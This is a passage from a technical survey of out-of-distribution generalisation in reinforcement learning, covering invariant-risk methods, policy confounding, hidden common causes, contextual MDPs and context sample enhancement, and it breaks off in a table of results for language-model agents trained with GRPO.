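Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, trained SAC to control simulated robot arms from images with random table and background colours. Their method, IBIT, learns models of the rewards and the dynamics, and represents images similarly if they lead to similar rewards. A second version added the REx penalty to the errors of the two models. Mozifian and colleagues found training with REx volatile, and suspected that large penalties early on were the cause.

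On a real arm, the best policy from IBIT touched its target in 8 out of 10 attempts, compared with 7 for the version with REx and 5 for DrQ, a form of SAC that trains on randomly shifted images. Ten attempts are too few to rank these methods, but they give no sign that REx improved on IBIT.

### Learned models for offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded experience, without letting it act in the task. In *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022) applied V-REx to recordings from several demonstrators, treating each demonstrator's data as a separate environment. The task's dynamics are the same in every data set and only the states and actions differ, so this is the kind of covariate shift that should suit REx.

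Their method, DIMORL, first learns a model that predicts the next state and the reward. It trains the model without a penalty until the predictions stop improving, then continues for the same number of passes with the V-REx penalty. SAC then learns a policy from short sequences of experience simulated by the model. The demonstrators were SAC agents at various stages of training, plus some that acted at random. Each of the three simulated robots had three data sets, and each data set combined 20,000 steps from each of five demonstrators.

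The penalty improved the models' predictions of how the task behaves under new demonstrators. For every robot and data set, REx raised both the average and the worst log-likelihood, which measures how much probability the model assigned to what actually happened. Results for squared error were mixed.

Clark and colleagues found no correlation between how well a model predicted new demonstrators' data, measured by average log-likelihood, and the return of the policy trained with it. One possible reason is that a policy can learn to seek out situations where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. Accuracy on demonstrators' data is weak evidence of accuracy in those situations. The comparison is also imperfect, because the simulated sequences started from different states in different data sets.

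Models trained with REx produced the policy with the highest average return in six of the nine data sets, about as many as would be expected if the penalty had no effect. The researchers tried three non-zero values of β (5, 10 and 20) and only one without a penalty, so by chance a non-zero value would be expected to come first in about three-quarters of the data sets, or nearly seven.

There is better evidence that REx made training more stable on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. With β at 10 or 20, the critic's predictions were less likely to grow out of control. On the data set that mixed weak and strong demonstrators, the best setting without REx averaged a return of 6,687 with a standard deviation of 4,888 over three seeds. The best setting with REx had almost the same average, 6,633, but a standard deviation of 499. With experienced demonstrators, the best average rose from 1,607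 without REx to 4,547 with it, still far below the best demonstrator's 14,511.

### Q-learning with two images of each state

Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2022), in *Domain invariant Q-learning for model-free robust continuous control under visual distractions*, applied the variance penalty directly to the critic. Their method, DIQL, renders every state twice, once as a clean image and once with a video background, changing colours and a moving camera. The two versions have the same state, action and reward, so neither covariate shift nor unequal reward noise can explain a difference in loss between them.

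Each critic update compares the critic's predictions for two successive observations. DIQL can use either of two images for the current state and either of two for the next, which gives four losses. It minimises all four and penalises their variance.

The experiments covered six control tasks at five levels of distraction, with four seeds each. DIQL scored roughly 30 per cent higher overall than the baseline. It did better than the baselines at all the distracting levels but lost some performance on clean images, as expected from a method that can raise the loss in the easiest environment. A version that simply averaged the losses over the two images did well on clean images but worse than plain SAC on distracting ones. The best penalty weight varied between tasks, from 0.1 for catching a ball in a cup to 5 for the walking robot.

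A follow-up study, *VIBR* (Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues, 2023), helps to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the paired images. A similar agent trained on all four combinations of images without the penalty (β = 0) still did much better than DrQ, which had access to the same two kinds of images. Replacing the variance penalty with the worst of the four losses worked almost as well as the full method. The penalty reduced the differences between the losses mainly at the start of training, which may have kept the critic from overfitting to clean images early on.

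Pairing gives the critic information that REx does not use. In the running example, the predictor 0.53x + 0.32z has equal losses in both training environments, but its estimates for the same state are 0.84s and 1.16s. Comparing these estimates would reveal the dependence on z with just two environments. The mixed combinations in DIQL have a similar effect because they train the critic's predictions for both images towards the same targets. Pairing requires a simulator that can show one state in two ways, or several cameras filming the same scene, whereas REx needs only a label for each example's environment.

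## Spurious correlations that arise within a single environment

IRM, REx and MISA all depend on differences between training environments. But a spurious correlation can also form inside a single environment, where there are no such differences. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes photocopies. The quickest way to the coffee machine is along a corridor, so the robot enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. One day something blocks the corridor, so the robot has to go through the printer room to get coffee, and it comes back with copies instead.

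The robot had only ever been in the printer room when someone had ordered copies. This correlation came from the robot's own choice of route, not from the layout of the office, so Suau and colleagues call the problem policy confounding.

### A maze with a signal at the start

Their main test is a small grid maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but it can remember past observations. The signal's colour indicates which of two goals at the far end is correct. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal, -1 for reaching the wrong one and a small penalty for every step.

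The correlation develops as the agent learns:

1. At first the agent wanders, so it may be anywhere in the maze after either signal. It has to use the signal to choose the right goal.
2. It then discovers two efficient routes, and takes the upper one after a green signal and the lower one after a purple signal.
3. Once it always takes these routes, being on the upper one means that the signal was green. Its location now identifies the right goal as well as the signal does, and forgetting the signal costs it nothing.

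The test maze has a patch of ice in the middle that moves the agent from the upper route to the lower one, or vice versa. An agent that remembers the signal can still reach the right goal, but one that relies on its location heads for the wrong goal. The agent could also have switched routes in the original maze, so the ice only forces it into situations that were already possible in training.

To check what the agent had learned, Suau and colleagues changed the signal in its memory and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps of PPO training, the agent had learned the correct rule, and the signal strongly affected its choice near the goals. By 100,000 steps the agent had lost this rule, and the signal mattered only at the start.

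The formal definition uses a representation Φ(s), which keeps some of the variables in the state s. A policy π confounds this representation if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same kind of difference appears in the probabilities of what Φ will be next. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy visits. The right side covers every state with the same value of Φ, whether or not the policy ever goes there. In the maze, suppose Φ is the agent's location. An agent on its usual routes always earns +1 at the green goal, but if an experimenter places it there, the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the signal.

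The proxy can even be a variable that the agent doesn't need for the task. An agent that always makes the same moves at the same times can choose its actions from a clock alone, much as the *Sonic* agents responded to the on-screen timer.

### Why comparing environments does not help

With one training environment, IRM's constraint adds nothing to ordinary loss minimisation, the variance penalty in REx is zero, and MISA's classifier has only one class to predict. More environments do not necessarily help, because the agent can learn to rely on the same kind of spurious correlation in each.

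Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, constructed such a case. An agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and must move to the centre. Each of the four training environments has its own starting arm and background colour. On the shortest routes, the colour alone determines the best action, so a rule that uses only the colour makes no mistakes in any environment. Neither IRM nor REx would penalise it. PPO learned all four environments perfectly but failed on a new colour.

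The agent can reach every arm in every environment, which gives 16 combinations of arm and colour, but it sees only four of them when it takes the shortest routes. Training on all 16 removes the correlation between colour and action.

Data from outside the agent's usual routes has the same effect in the T-Maze. Suppose 90 per cent of an agent's visits to the green goal come from its settled routine and 10 per cent from earlier wandering, when either signal was equally likely. Over all these visits, the signal is green 95 per cent of the time. The best prediction of the reward from location alone is 0.9, with a mean squared error of 0.19, while a prediction that also uses the signal has no error. Ordinary training on the pooled data therefore favours using the signal, without labels or an invariance penalty.

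### Which algorithms failed

This explains the difference Suau and colleagues found between PPO, which trains only on recent experience, and DQN, which stores old steps in a replay buffer. They tested both in the T-Maze and two other gridworlds, with ten random seeds. In Key2Door, the agent must fetch a key before going to a door, and in the test it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent can see its full position, but it learns to ignore which row it is in because its usual route stays in the top row. A diversion then forces it onto the bottom row.

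In all three, PPO's return in the test version rose at first, then fell once the agent had settled on a route. DQN stayed optimal in both versions long after it had found the best policy. Suau and colleagues report learning curves but no table of final returns.

DQN's advantage depended on the size of its replay buffer. With a buffer of 100,000 steps it generalised in the T-Maze, but with 10,000 its test return declined. DQN stopped exploring after 20,000 steps in these runs, so by step 30,000 the smaller buffer contained no exploratory steps. The larger buffer would lose its last exploratory steps by step 120,000, so DQN might well fail with that buffer too in a much longer run.

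Continuing to take random actions also helped in the T-Maze. DQN with the small buffer could generalise if it kept acting randomly 10 per cent of the time, and PPO's test return no longer fell when random actions replaced 20 per cent of its choices. The same treatment worked in Diversion but not in Key2Door. It may have failed in Key2Door because small random deviations almost never take the agent to the cell next to the door without the key. In a later version of that environment, an agent that chooses the best action only 90 per cent of the time still has the key on 99.9 per cent of its visits to that cell.

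### Robots that cannot take over from one another

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured a similar failure in more complex tasks. They trained ten agents with each algorithm to control simulated walking robots, then made each agent take over in the middle of another agent's successful run. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot fell or otherwise failed, for pairs of agents trained with the same algorithm.

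| Robot | PPO, own states | PPO, another agent's states | SAC, own states | SAC, another agent's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9 | 81.6 | 0.9 | 38.0 |
| Walker2d | 0.0 | 70.1 | 0.8 | 26.9 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 56.5 | 0.4 | 32.6 |
| Ant | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

Each agent balanced its robot in its own posture, and different Humanoid agents visited states that barely overlapped. Ant has four legs and rarely falls, which probably explains its low failure rates. SAC did better than PPO on every robot, but its replay pool and bonus for randomness did not prevent the failure.

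Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding, because an agent that always holds one posture could come to rely on any variable correlated with that posture. This is plausible, but Lan and colleagues did not test which inputs the agents used. The agents may instead have failed because they had never practised recovering from the other postures.

### How advantages weaken a habit

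PPO normally trains its actor on advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) argues that advantages should protect an agent against policy confounding, and that a common detail of PPO's implementation removes this protection.

Suau's main example is a Key2Door corridor with locations numbered 0 to 6. Moving right from location 6 opens the door and earns a reward of 1 if the agent has the key, and earns nothing otherwise. The agent can observe whether it has the key, but suppose its critic has learned to use only the location. The table shows what happens at location 6 as the policy improves.

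| Chance of choosing the best action | Visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The alternative is to train the actor on Q-values, the expected returns themselves. The Q-value of moving right is always 1 with the key and 0 without it. Every successful visit would strengthen the habit of moving right at location 6 by the same amount, and a visit without the key would not weaken it. With advantages, the habit gets almost no further reinforcement once it is established, while a rare mistake produces a strong correction.

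The general formula is

A(s, a) = (1 − p)(Q(s, a) − Q̃).

Here p is the probability of this state and action given the information the critic uses, and Q̃ is the average value of the other state–action pairs that match on that information. Common state–action pairs have a high p and so a small advantage. With unlimited data, Q-values and advantages would give the same average update. The difference matters in small batches, where the agent may have the key on every visit to location 6.

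Most PPO implementations also normalise advantages, rescaling each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a batch contains only visits to location 6 with the key, and the agent moves right in 90 per cent of them. The advantage of moving right is 0.006 (last row of the table's third column), and the advantage of moving left, from Suau's figures, is −0.044. Normalising turns these into about 0.33 and −3. The advantage of moving right would become 0.33 however small it had been, so the habit keeps growing.

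The experiments used the same three gridworlds, again with ten seeds. PPO agents trained on unnormalised advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in the test versions. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, gave similar results. In Key2Door, normalising the advantages made PPO fail the test as it had in the earlier paper, which supports Suau's explanation of that failure. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

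It is less clear that the scaling works by directing the agent's attention to causes. In the T-Maze, agents trained on advantages kept using many different routes, so their location never became such a reliable proxy for the signal. Weaker reinforcement may help mainly by preventing the agent from settling on one route. Suau draws no conclusions about complex tasks and stresses that advantages do not guarantee a causal representation. The result fits Raileanu and Fergus's finding that predicting advantages instead of values helped in Procgen, although their method changed what the actor's network learned to predict.

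### Starting from more places

Random actions were not enough in Key2Door because the agent almost never reached the door without the key. Starting some training episodes at the door without the key would supply the missing experience. Lan and colleagues tried this approach with SAC, starting episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training and choosing those where its critic now predicted a low return. On Humanoid, the failure rate from states visited by other SAC agents fell from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent, and ordinary performance did not drop. Choosing old states at random reduced the failure rate only to 19.7 per cent. The method requires a simulator that can return to any earlier state.

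Weltevrede and colleagues' method, Explore-Go, does not need such resets. At the start of each training episode, a separate exploration policy acts for a random number of steps. The main agent then takes over, treats its current state as the start of the task, and learns only from what happens afterwards. In the cross, Explore-Go generalised to the new colour. It also improved test performance in a first-person maze and, for both PPO and DQN, in Four Rooms, a navigation task with 200 training layouts.

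The handover matters because exploration can itself introduce errors. When an agent wanders into unfamiliar states, its critic has little basis for predicting the return, and training on its wrong predictions can create new spurious correlations. In Four Rooms, a version of DQN that explored throughout training covered more of the possible states and actions than DQN with Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and it generalised worse. With Explore-Go, the agent tries to solve the task from each new starting point, so it collects data on what its own policy achieves there. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not fully isolate the effect of accurate values. Most of their tasks also involve reaching a target, where varied starting points are easiest to use.

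### Hidden common causes

An agent cannot break every correlation by varying its behaviour. A self-driving car may meet heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night because people travel mostly during the day. Brightness does not cause traffic, but both depend on the time of day. If the car learns to predict traffic from brightness, it may drive badly on a night when a large public event brings heavy traffic. Taking other routes or driving differently would not break the correlation, because the car's actions do not control the sun or how many people are on the road.

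Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) study hidden common causes of this kind in *Seeing is not Believing*. They note that methods for learning invariant features assume access to several environments in which the hidden cause takes different values. Dividing one city's recordings into day and night would not be enough if traffic were always heavy by day and light at night, because neither group would show light traffic by day or heavy traffic at night.

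Their model adds a hidden variable c to the usual dynamics. Each part i of the next state follows

s′ⁱ ~ Pⁱ(· | s, a, c), with c drawn from a distribution P_c.

One value of c can affect several parts of the state at once and so make them correlated. The goal is a policy with the best worst-case return over a set U of distributions for c around the training distribution:

maximise over π: min over P in U of the expected return of π when c follows P.

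Older robust methods usually allow the dynamics as a whole to vary by a limited amount. A tight limit covers slight disturbances but not heavy traffic at night, while a loose one includes many changes that could never happen, which makes the agent too cautious. Varying c instead changes the state only in ways that the hidden cause could produce.

Ding and colleagues prove that this can make a large difference, using a task that lasts T steps in which only the agent's first action matters. In training, c is always 0, and choosing action 0 gives a reward of 1 at every later step, while choosing action 1 gives none. If c is 1, the outcomes are reversed. A policy that is robust only in the older sense always chooses action 0. If c can take either value in the test, that policy guarantees an average return of only 1, while choosing at random guarantees 1 + (T − 1)/2, which is 50.5 for T = 100.

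### Swapping parts of the state

An agent does not observe c and usually does not know how it affects the state. Ding and colleagues' algorithm, RSC-SAC, imitates a change in c by editing recorded states. It picks one variable at random and replaces its value with the value from another recorded state. The other state should differ as much as possible in that variable and as little as possible in the rest, so the algorithm maximises

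(difference in the chosen variable)² / (total squared difference in the others).

For example, the method might edit a state by combining the brightness of a night-time recording with the traffic of a daytime one. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward for the edited state. A penalty encourages this model to use few inputs for each prediction, so that it drops unnecessary links between variables. SAC trains on a mixture of real and edited steps.

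The experiments covered four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks. The table gives test rewards, scaled so that plain SAC scores 1 in training. The "best other method" is the highest scorer on each task among six alternatives, including other robust methods and methods for learning invariant features.

| Task | What changes in the test | SAC | Best other method | RSC-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
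| Brightness | Traffic is heavy in the evening instead of by day | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Behaviour | The other car slows down instead of speeding up | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross when the light is red instead of green | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Car type | Trucks are fast and motorcycles slow | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| Lift | The red and green cubes swap sides | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
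| Stack | Cube and plate are on opposite sides, not the same side | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Wipe | The cube's side no longer matches the shape of the dirt | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Door | Near doors have high handles and far ones low handles | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

RSC-SAC had the highest test reward on all eight tasks and still scored between 0.92 and 1.06 in training. Penalising large weights in the first layer of SAC's networks also helped when one of the two correlated variables was irrelevant, such as the colour of a cube. It did not help when both mattered, as in Stack, because the agent then has to use both in new combinations.

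In the Behaviour task, RSC-SAC without the swaps still scored 0.66, far above plain SAC's 0.13, so training on the model's predictions must have helped by itself. That task is an imperfect example of a hidden common cause, because the test changes how the other car reacts. RSC-SAC worked well when between 20 and 70 per cent of the data was edited, but above 80 per cent its performance fell sharply in both training and test conditions.

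The learned model has to determine from the original recordings which of two correlated variables matters, because editing the data does not by itself show this. In the running example, ERM used only the copy z when all the data came from k = 1. A model that uses few inputs would do the same, and any edited examples it labelled would strengthen the reliance on the copy. This is easier in the driving tasks, probably because nearby cars move from moment to moment while the brightness stays much the same, so the recordings contain evidence about which of them affects the drive.

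Swaps can also produce impossible states and, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, sometimes break true causal links. If a state gives a pole's angle as a sine and a cosine, replacing only the sine usually leaves a pair that matches no angle. The experiments used states of 12 to 110 numbers, most of which had a clear meaning. In a camera image, replacing one pixel would not change the time of day, so the method would first need a representation that separates brightness from traffic.

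## When the dynamics change: generalising from one training setting

Invariant methods assume that the best action is the same in every environment, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring which one it is in. This assumption fails when a robot's mass or the floor's friction changes, because the same push then has a different effect. The environment identifier misled the cart-pole agent, but a friction reading could help a robot open a door with a stiffer hinge.

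### Contextual MDPs

The standard model for such tasks comes from Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. They had in mind a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, location and device. A contextual MDP has one set of states, one set of actions and a context c that identifies the environment. If the dynamics are deterministic, each step follows

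s′ = f(s, a, c), with reward R(s, a, s′, c).

A context-unaware policy chooses its action from s alone, and a context-aware policy uses both s and c. In a block MDP, by contrast, f and R are the same in every environment and only the observations differ.

A pendulum with a motor at its pivot shows why c can matter. Let θ be its angle from upright, u the motor's torque and m its mass. With a length of 1 and gravity set to 2, the angular acceleration is

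3 sin θ + 3u/m.

Suppose the task is to hold the pendulum still at 30 degrees, where sin θ = 0.5. This takes a torque of −0.5 if the mass is 1 and −1 if the mass is 2. A context-unaware policy has to apply the same torque in both cases. If it applies −0.75, the light pendulum accelerates towards upright at 0.75 and the heavy one accelerates away from it at 0.375.

### When the agent needs to know the context

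Some changes in dynamics don't require a different policy. In *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023) prove that a policy that isn't given the context can do well when progress in one context is also progress in the others, but can do arbitrarily badly when it is not. In their simplest test, the agent must keep a point near zero, and its action a moves the point at velocity c·a, where c is the context. The agents trained with c set to −5, −1, 1 and 5. Reversing the sign of c reverses the correct action, so the agent that wasn't given c failed, while agents that received it did reasonably well or better.

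However, giving the agent the context can bring back the problem of spurious features. Beukman and colleagues also trained agents on cart-poles of different lengths and added irrelevant numbers to the context. These were always 1 in training and 0 in the test. One extra number did little harm, but adding more significantly reduced the performance of an agent that received the state and context as one list. Training had not constrained how the agent would respond to a change in these inputs, as with the warning lamp that stayed off throughout training.

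Beukman and colleagues proposed the Decision Adapter, an architecture in which a second network uses the context to generate some of the weights of the network that processes the state. With 100 irrelevant numbers added to the context, it still did significantly better than the ordinary agent did with 20. However, it could overfit if the range of training contexts was too narrow.

The agent may also work out the context itself. The method in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) infers hidden properties such as gravity and friction from the agent's recent history. Sometimes the current state is enough. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) studied a small grid where a hidden wind pushes the agent towards one wall. They measured how much knowing the wind improves predictions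 of the next state, using nats, a unit of information.

When every interior position and every wind were equally likely, knowing the wind improved prediction by 0.871 nats. At the positions a randomly moving agent reached, the improvement was only 0.077 nats, partly because walls block the wind's effect but mostly because the agent's position already shows which way the wind has been blowing. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps raised the improvement to 0.723 nats. Smirnov and colleagues did not train any policies, so these figures concern prediction, not return. They suggest a reason why showing an agent the context sometimes brings little benefit, as *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes of earlier experiments.

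### Interpolation and extrapolation tests

A test interpolates if the new contexts lie within the range of the training contexts, and extrapolates if they lie outside it. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) was an early systematic comparison of the two. It used fixed, random and extreme versions of each of six control tasks. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot must travel 20 metres, the versions differed in motor power, body density and friction. Power, for example, was 0.75 in the fixed version, between 0.6 and 0.9 in the random version, and either 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.9 to 1.1 in the extreme version. The agents did not observe these parameters.

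The "default" score is the success rate after training and testing on the fixed version, and "interpolation" is the same for the random version. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three success rates: training on fixed and testing on random, training on fixed and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme. The table gives percentages for PPO with a standard feed-forward network, averaged over five runs.

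| Task | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |
| CartPole | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.2 |
| MountainCar | 100.0 | 84.1 | 90.2 |
| Average of all six tasks | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |

Hopper shows the expected decline, although its interpolation score varied widely between runs (standard deviation 16.7). MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill, does not follow this pattern. Packer and colleagues suspect that its extreme version includes many easy cases, with a light car and a strong engine. A parameter's distance from the training range is therefore not a reliable measure of difficulty.

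They also tested two methods designed for generalisation. EPOpt, which trains on the worst tenth of episodes, raised PPO's scores on Hopper to 80.8 for interpolation and 21.4 for extrapolation, but made PPO worse on three of the other tasks. RL², which gives the agent a memory so it can adapt to its environment, almost never succeeded on Hopper.

In the interpolation test, the agent's training was more varied than is usual in this field, with new parameters in each of its 15,000 episodes. With a single training context, any other context requires extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard policy to respond correctly to values entirely outside its training range, so a method for this case needs another source of information.

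### Samples from contexts the agent has never visited

Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, get that information from the task's equations. An engineer may know the form of a robot's equations of motion without knowing the mass it will carry. The derivatives of these equations with respect to the context show how each recorded step would have differed in a slightly different context.

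Their method is called context sample enhancement (CSE). Suppose the agent trains in context c₀, takes action a in state s, and reaches s′ with reward r. For a nearby context c₀ + Δc, CSE keeps s and a and computes

new next state = s′ + (∂f/∂c)·Δc

new reward = r + (∂R/∂c)·Δc + (∂R/∂s′)·(∂f/∂c)·Δc,

with all the derivatives taken at c₀. The reward has two corrections because the context can change the reward directly and can also change it by leading to a different next state.

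Training is otherwise unchanged. SAC draws steps from its replay pool, CSE shifts each one by a random Δc of length 0.1, and the agent learns from the altered step with c₀ + Δc as its context. The policy receives the context as an input, so it can learn to act differently when the context changes.

The method assumes that the agent observes the context, which stays fixed during an episode, and observes the derivatives at every step. The dynamics and reward must change smoothly with the context, and CSE needs both to be deterministic. Chapman and colleagues also extend the theory to random dynamics, but they give no practical way to generate samples for that case.

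### Why the error grows with the square of the distance

In the pendulum example, each unit of torque adds 3/m to the acceleration. CSE replaces this curve with 3(2 − m), its tangent line at the training mass of 1.

| Mass | True effect of torque | CSE's approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.73 | 2.70 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

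Doubling the distance from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the error by almost four. CSE approximates a smooth function by its value at c₀ plus its slope times the distance, and by Taylor's theorem the error is at most proportional to the distance squared. Under this approximation, the motor has no effect at a mass of 2 and pushes the wrong way at larger masses. CSE avoids this region by generating samples only within 0.1 of the training context, but the policy still has to extrapolate beyond that range.

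These small errors build up over an episode. Let Q be the true value of an action under some policy, Q̂ its value in the approximate task, and d the distance between c and c₀. Chapman and colleagues prove that

|Q̂ − Q| ≤ d²/(1 − γ) · [ B_R + γ(1 + L)·B_f·G / (1 − γ·max(1, D(1 + L))) ].

B_R and B_f bound the curvature of the reward and the dynamics, and G is the sum of the largest reward and its steepest slope. D is the steepest slope of the dynamics, and L bounds how fast the policy changes with the state. If the reward and dynamics are linear in all their variables, both curvatures are zero and so is the error. The second term is larger because an error in the next state affects every later step. Even in the best case, that term multiplies the dynamics error by nearly 10,000 when γ = 0.99.

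If the values in the two tasks differ by at most δ for every sufficiently smooth policy, a policy within ε of the best in the approximate task is within 2δ + 2ε of the best in the true one. Chapman and colleagues checked the square law on a small grid where the agent sometimes slips. They solved the task exactly for 100 slipping probabilities and found that, near c₀, the error grew roughly as the square of the distance from c₀.

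The theorem for deterministic dynamics requires γ(D + B_f·d)(1 + L) to be less than 1, which is hard to satisfy in control tasks. When the pendulum in the experiments is near upright, a small tilt grows by about 3.5 per cent per time step, so D is at least 1.035. With γ = 0.99, the condition fails even for a policy that ignores the state. The bound explains how the error behaves but does not guarantee the pendulum results.

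In the running example, suppose that training covers only k = 1, the predictor receives k, and the experimenter knows how the scaled copy z depends on k. CSE would then supply correct samples for k between 0.9 and 1.1. The correct gain on z is 1/k, and a predictor that extrapolated this gain linearly from its slope at k = 1 would use 2 − k. At k = 1.1 the squared error is 0.0001, but at k = 3 the predictor's gain is −1 and the squared error is 16.

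### Results against ordinary training and randomisation

Chapman and colleagues compared CSE with ordinary training in the single context and with local domain randomisation, which collects real episodes from contexts 0.1 away from c₀. Local domain randomisation therefore trains on many contexts, and its samples contain no approximation error. They trained ten policies per method and tested them over much wider ranges of contexts. The table summarises their learning curves and plots of return against context.

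| Task | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleDirection | Drift and rewarded direction | CSE and randomisation similar, both far above ordinary training |
| PendulumGoal | Gravity | CSE and randomisation above ordinary training |
| PendulumGoal | Torque needed at the goal | As for gravity, with CSE far ahead of randomisation above 0.6 |
| PendulumGoal | Mass | All similar up to about 1.6, then ordinary training best |
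| PendulumGoal | Length | All similar |
| CartGoal | Gravity | Ordinary training best |
| CartGoal | Pole length | Randomisation best |
| CartGoal | Goal position | CSE best for distant goals |
| CheetahVelocity | Target speed | CSE and randomisation usually best, ordinary training best above 2.6 |
| AntGoal | Direction of the goal | CSE at least equal to randomisation, both above ordinary training |

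CSE usually matches local randomisation without collecting any data outside the training context. It may sometimes do better because it can shift the same recorded step in a new direction each time SAC uses it, whereas randomisation gets one context per episode.

CSE's gains over ordinary training are clearest when the goal changes. When only a physical property changes, the gain is clear only for gravity in PendulumGoal, and ordinary training did as well or better for several other properties. The results on the simulated cheetah and ant are weaker evidence about changes in dynamics, because the context there changes only the reward. The derivative of the dynamics with respect to the context is therefore zero, and CSE recalculates only the reward. An experimenter who knows the reward formula could calculate the reward exactly for any goal, however far it is from the training goal.

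SimpleDirection is unusually favourable to CSE. The state moves by a + c at each step and the reward is s′·c. The training context is c = 0, so every reward in training is zero and ordinary training gives the agent no reason to prefer any action. CSE supplies a reward signal, s′·Δc, which differs from the true reward by only 0.01 when Δc has length 0.1.

### Knowledge of the physics or varied environments

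Invariant methods require no equations, but they need several varied training environments that share the best actions. CSE needs only one environment and allows the best action to change between environments, but someone has to supply the derivatives and, when the agent is in use, measure the context. A robot that cannot weigh its load, for example, would first have to estimate the weight. Chapman and colleagues leave noisy derivatives and hidden contexts to future work.

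Another option, when a simulator can easily generate environments, is to vary them widely. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained a racing drone on generated tracks, replacing a track about 3,000 times during training. The resulting policy succeeded on 69.8 per cent of attempts on unseen tracks, compared with 0.0 per cent for policies trained on one track. On four standard tracks it was only 14.5 per cent slower than policies trained for each. The track layout varied and the drone's physics did not, but varying the dynamics would similarly require the experimenter to be able to create that variety.

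Someone who has the full equations could also simulate distant contexts directly instead of using CSE. CSE is more attractive when the data come from a real machine that would be expensive to rebuild with other masses or lengths. It starts from what the machine did and uses the equations only for the difference between contexts, so an error that is the same in every context cancels out. Chapman and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, so they did not test this advantage.

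CSE could in principle also teach an agent to ignore a spurious feature. For example, the context might include the colour of a key. Colour does not affect the dynamics or the reward, so the derivatives of both with respect to colour are zero. CSE would then produce copies of each step that differ only in colour, and the agent would learn that colour makes no difference, at least near the training colour. But the experimenter would have to know beforehand that colour is irrelevant, whereas invariant methods are designed to infer this from the data.

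## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

The agents in the earlier experiments began with random network weights, so they could learn about a task only from their training environments. A language-model agent begins with a network already trained to predict text from a vast range of sources. It reads a written observation, usually reasons in writing, and then writes its next action, such as a search query or "open fridge". Reinforcement learning trains the network further. What the network learned in pretraining, such as what a fridge is, might help the agent generalise from fewer environments and make it less likely to be misled by a meaningless cue.

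Most studies of such agents use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works without a critic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt i earns a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If six of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and two fail with 0, each success has an advantage of about 0.58 and each failure about −1.73. Training then makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, including any that contributed nothing to the success.

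### Training in one environment and testing in four others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents based on the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They trained each agent in one of five text environments and tested it in all five. In WebShop the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts items from *Minecraft*, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it follows simple instructions in a grid world. The table gives the 7B model's average scores out of 100.

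| Training environment | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.65 |
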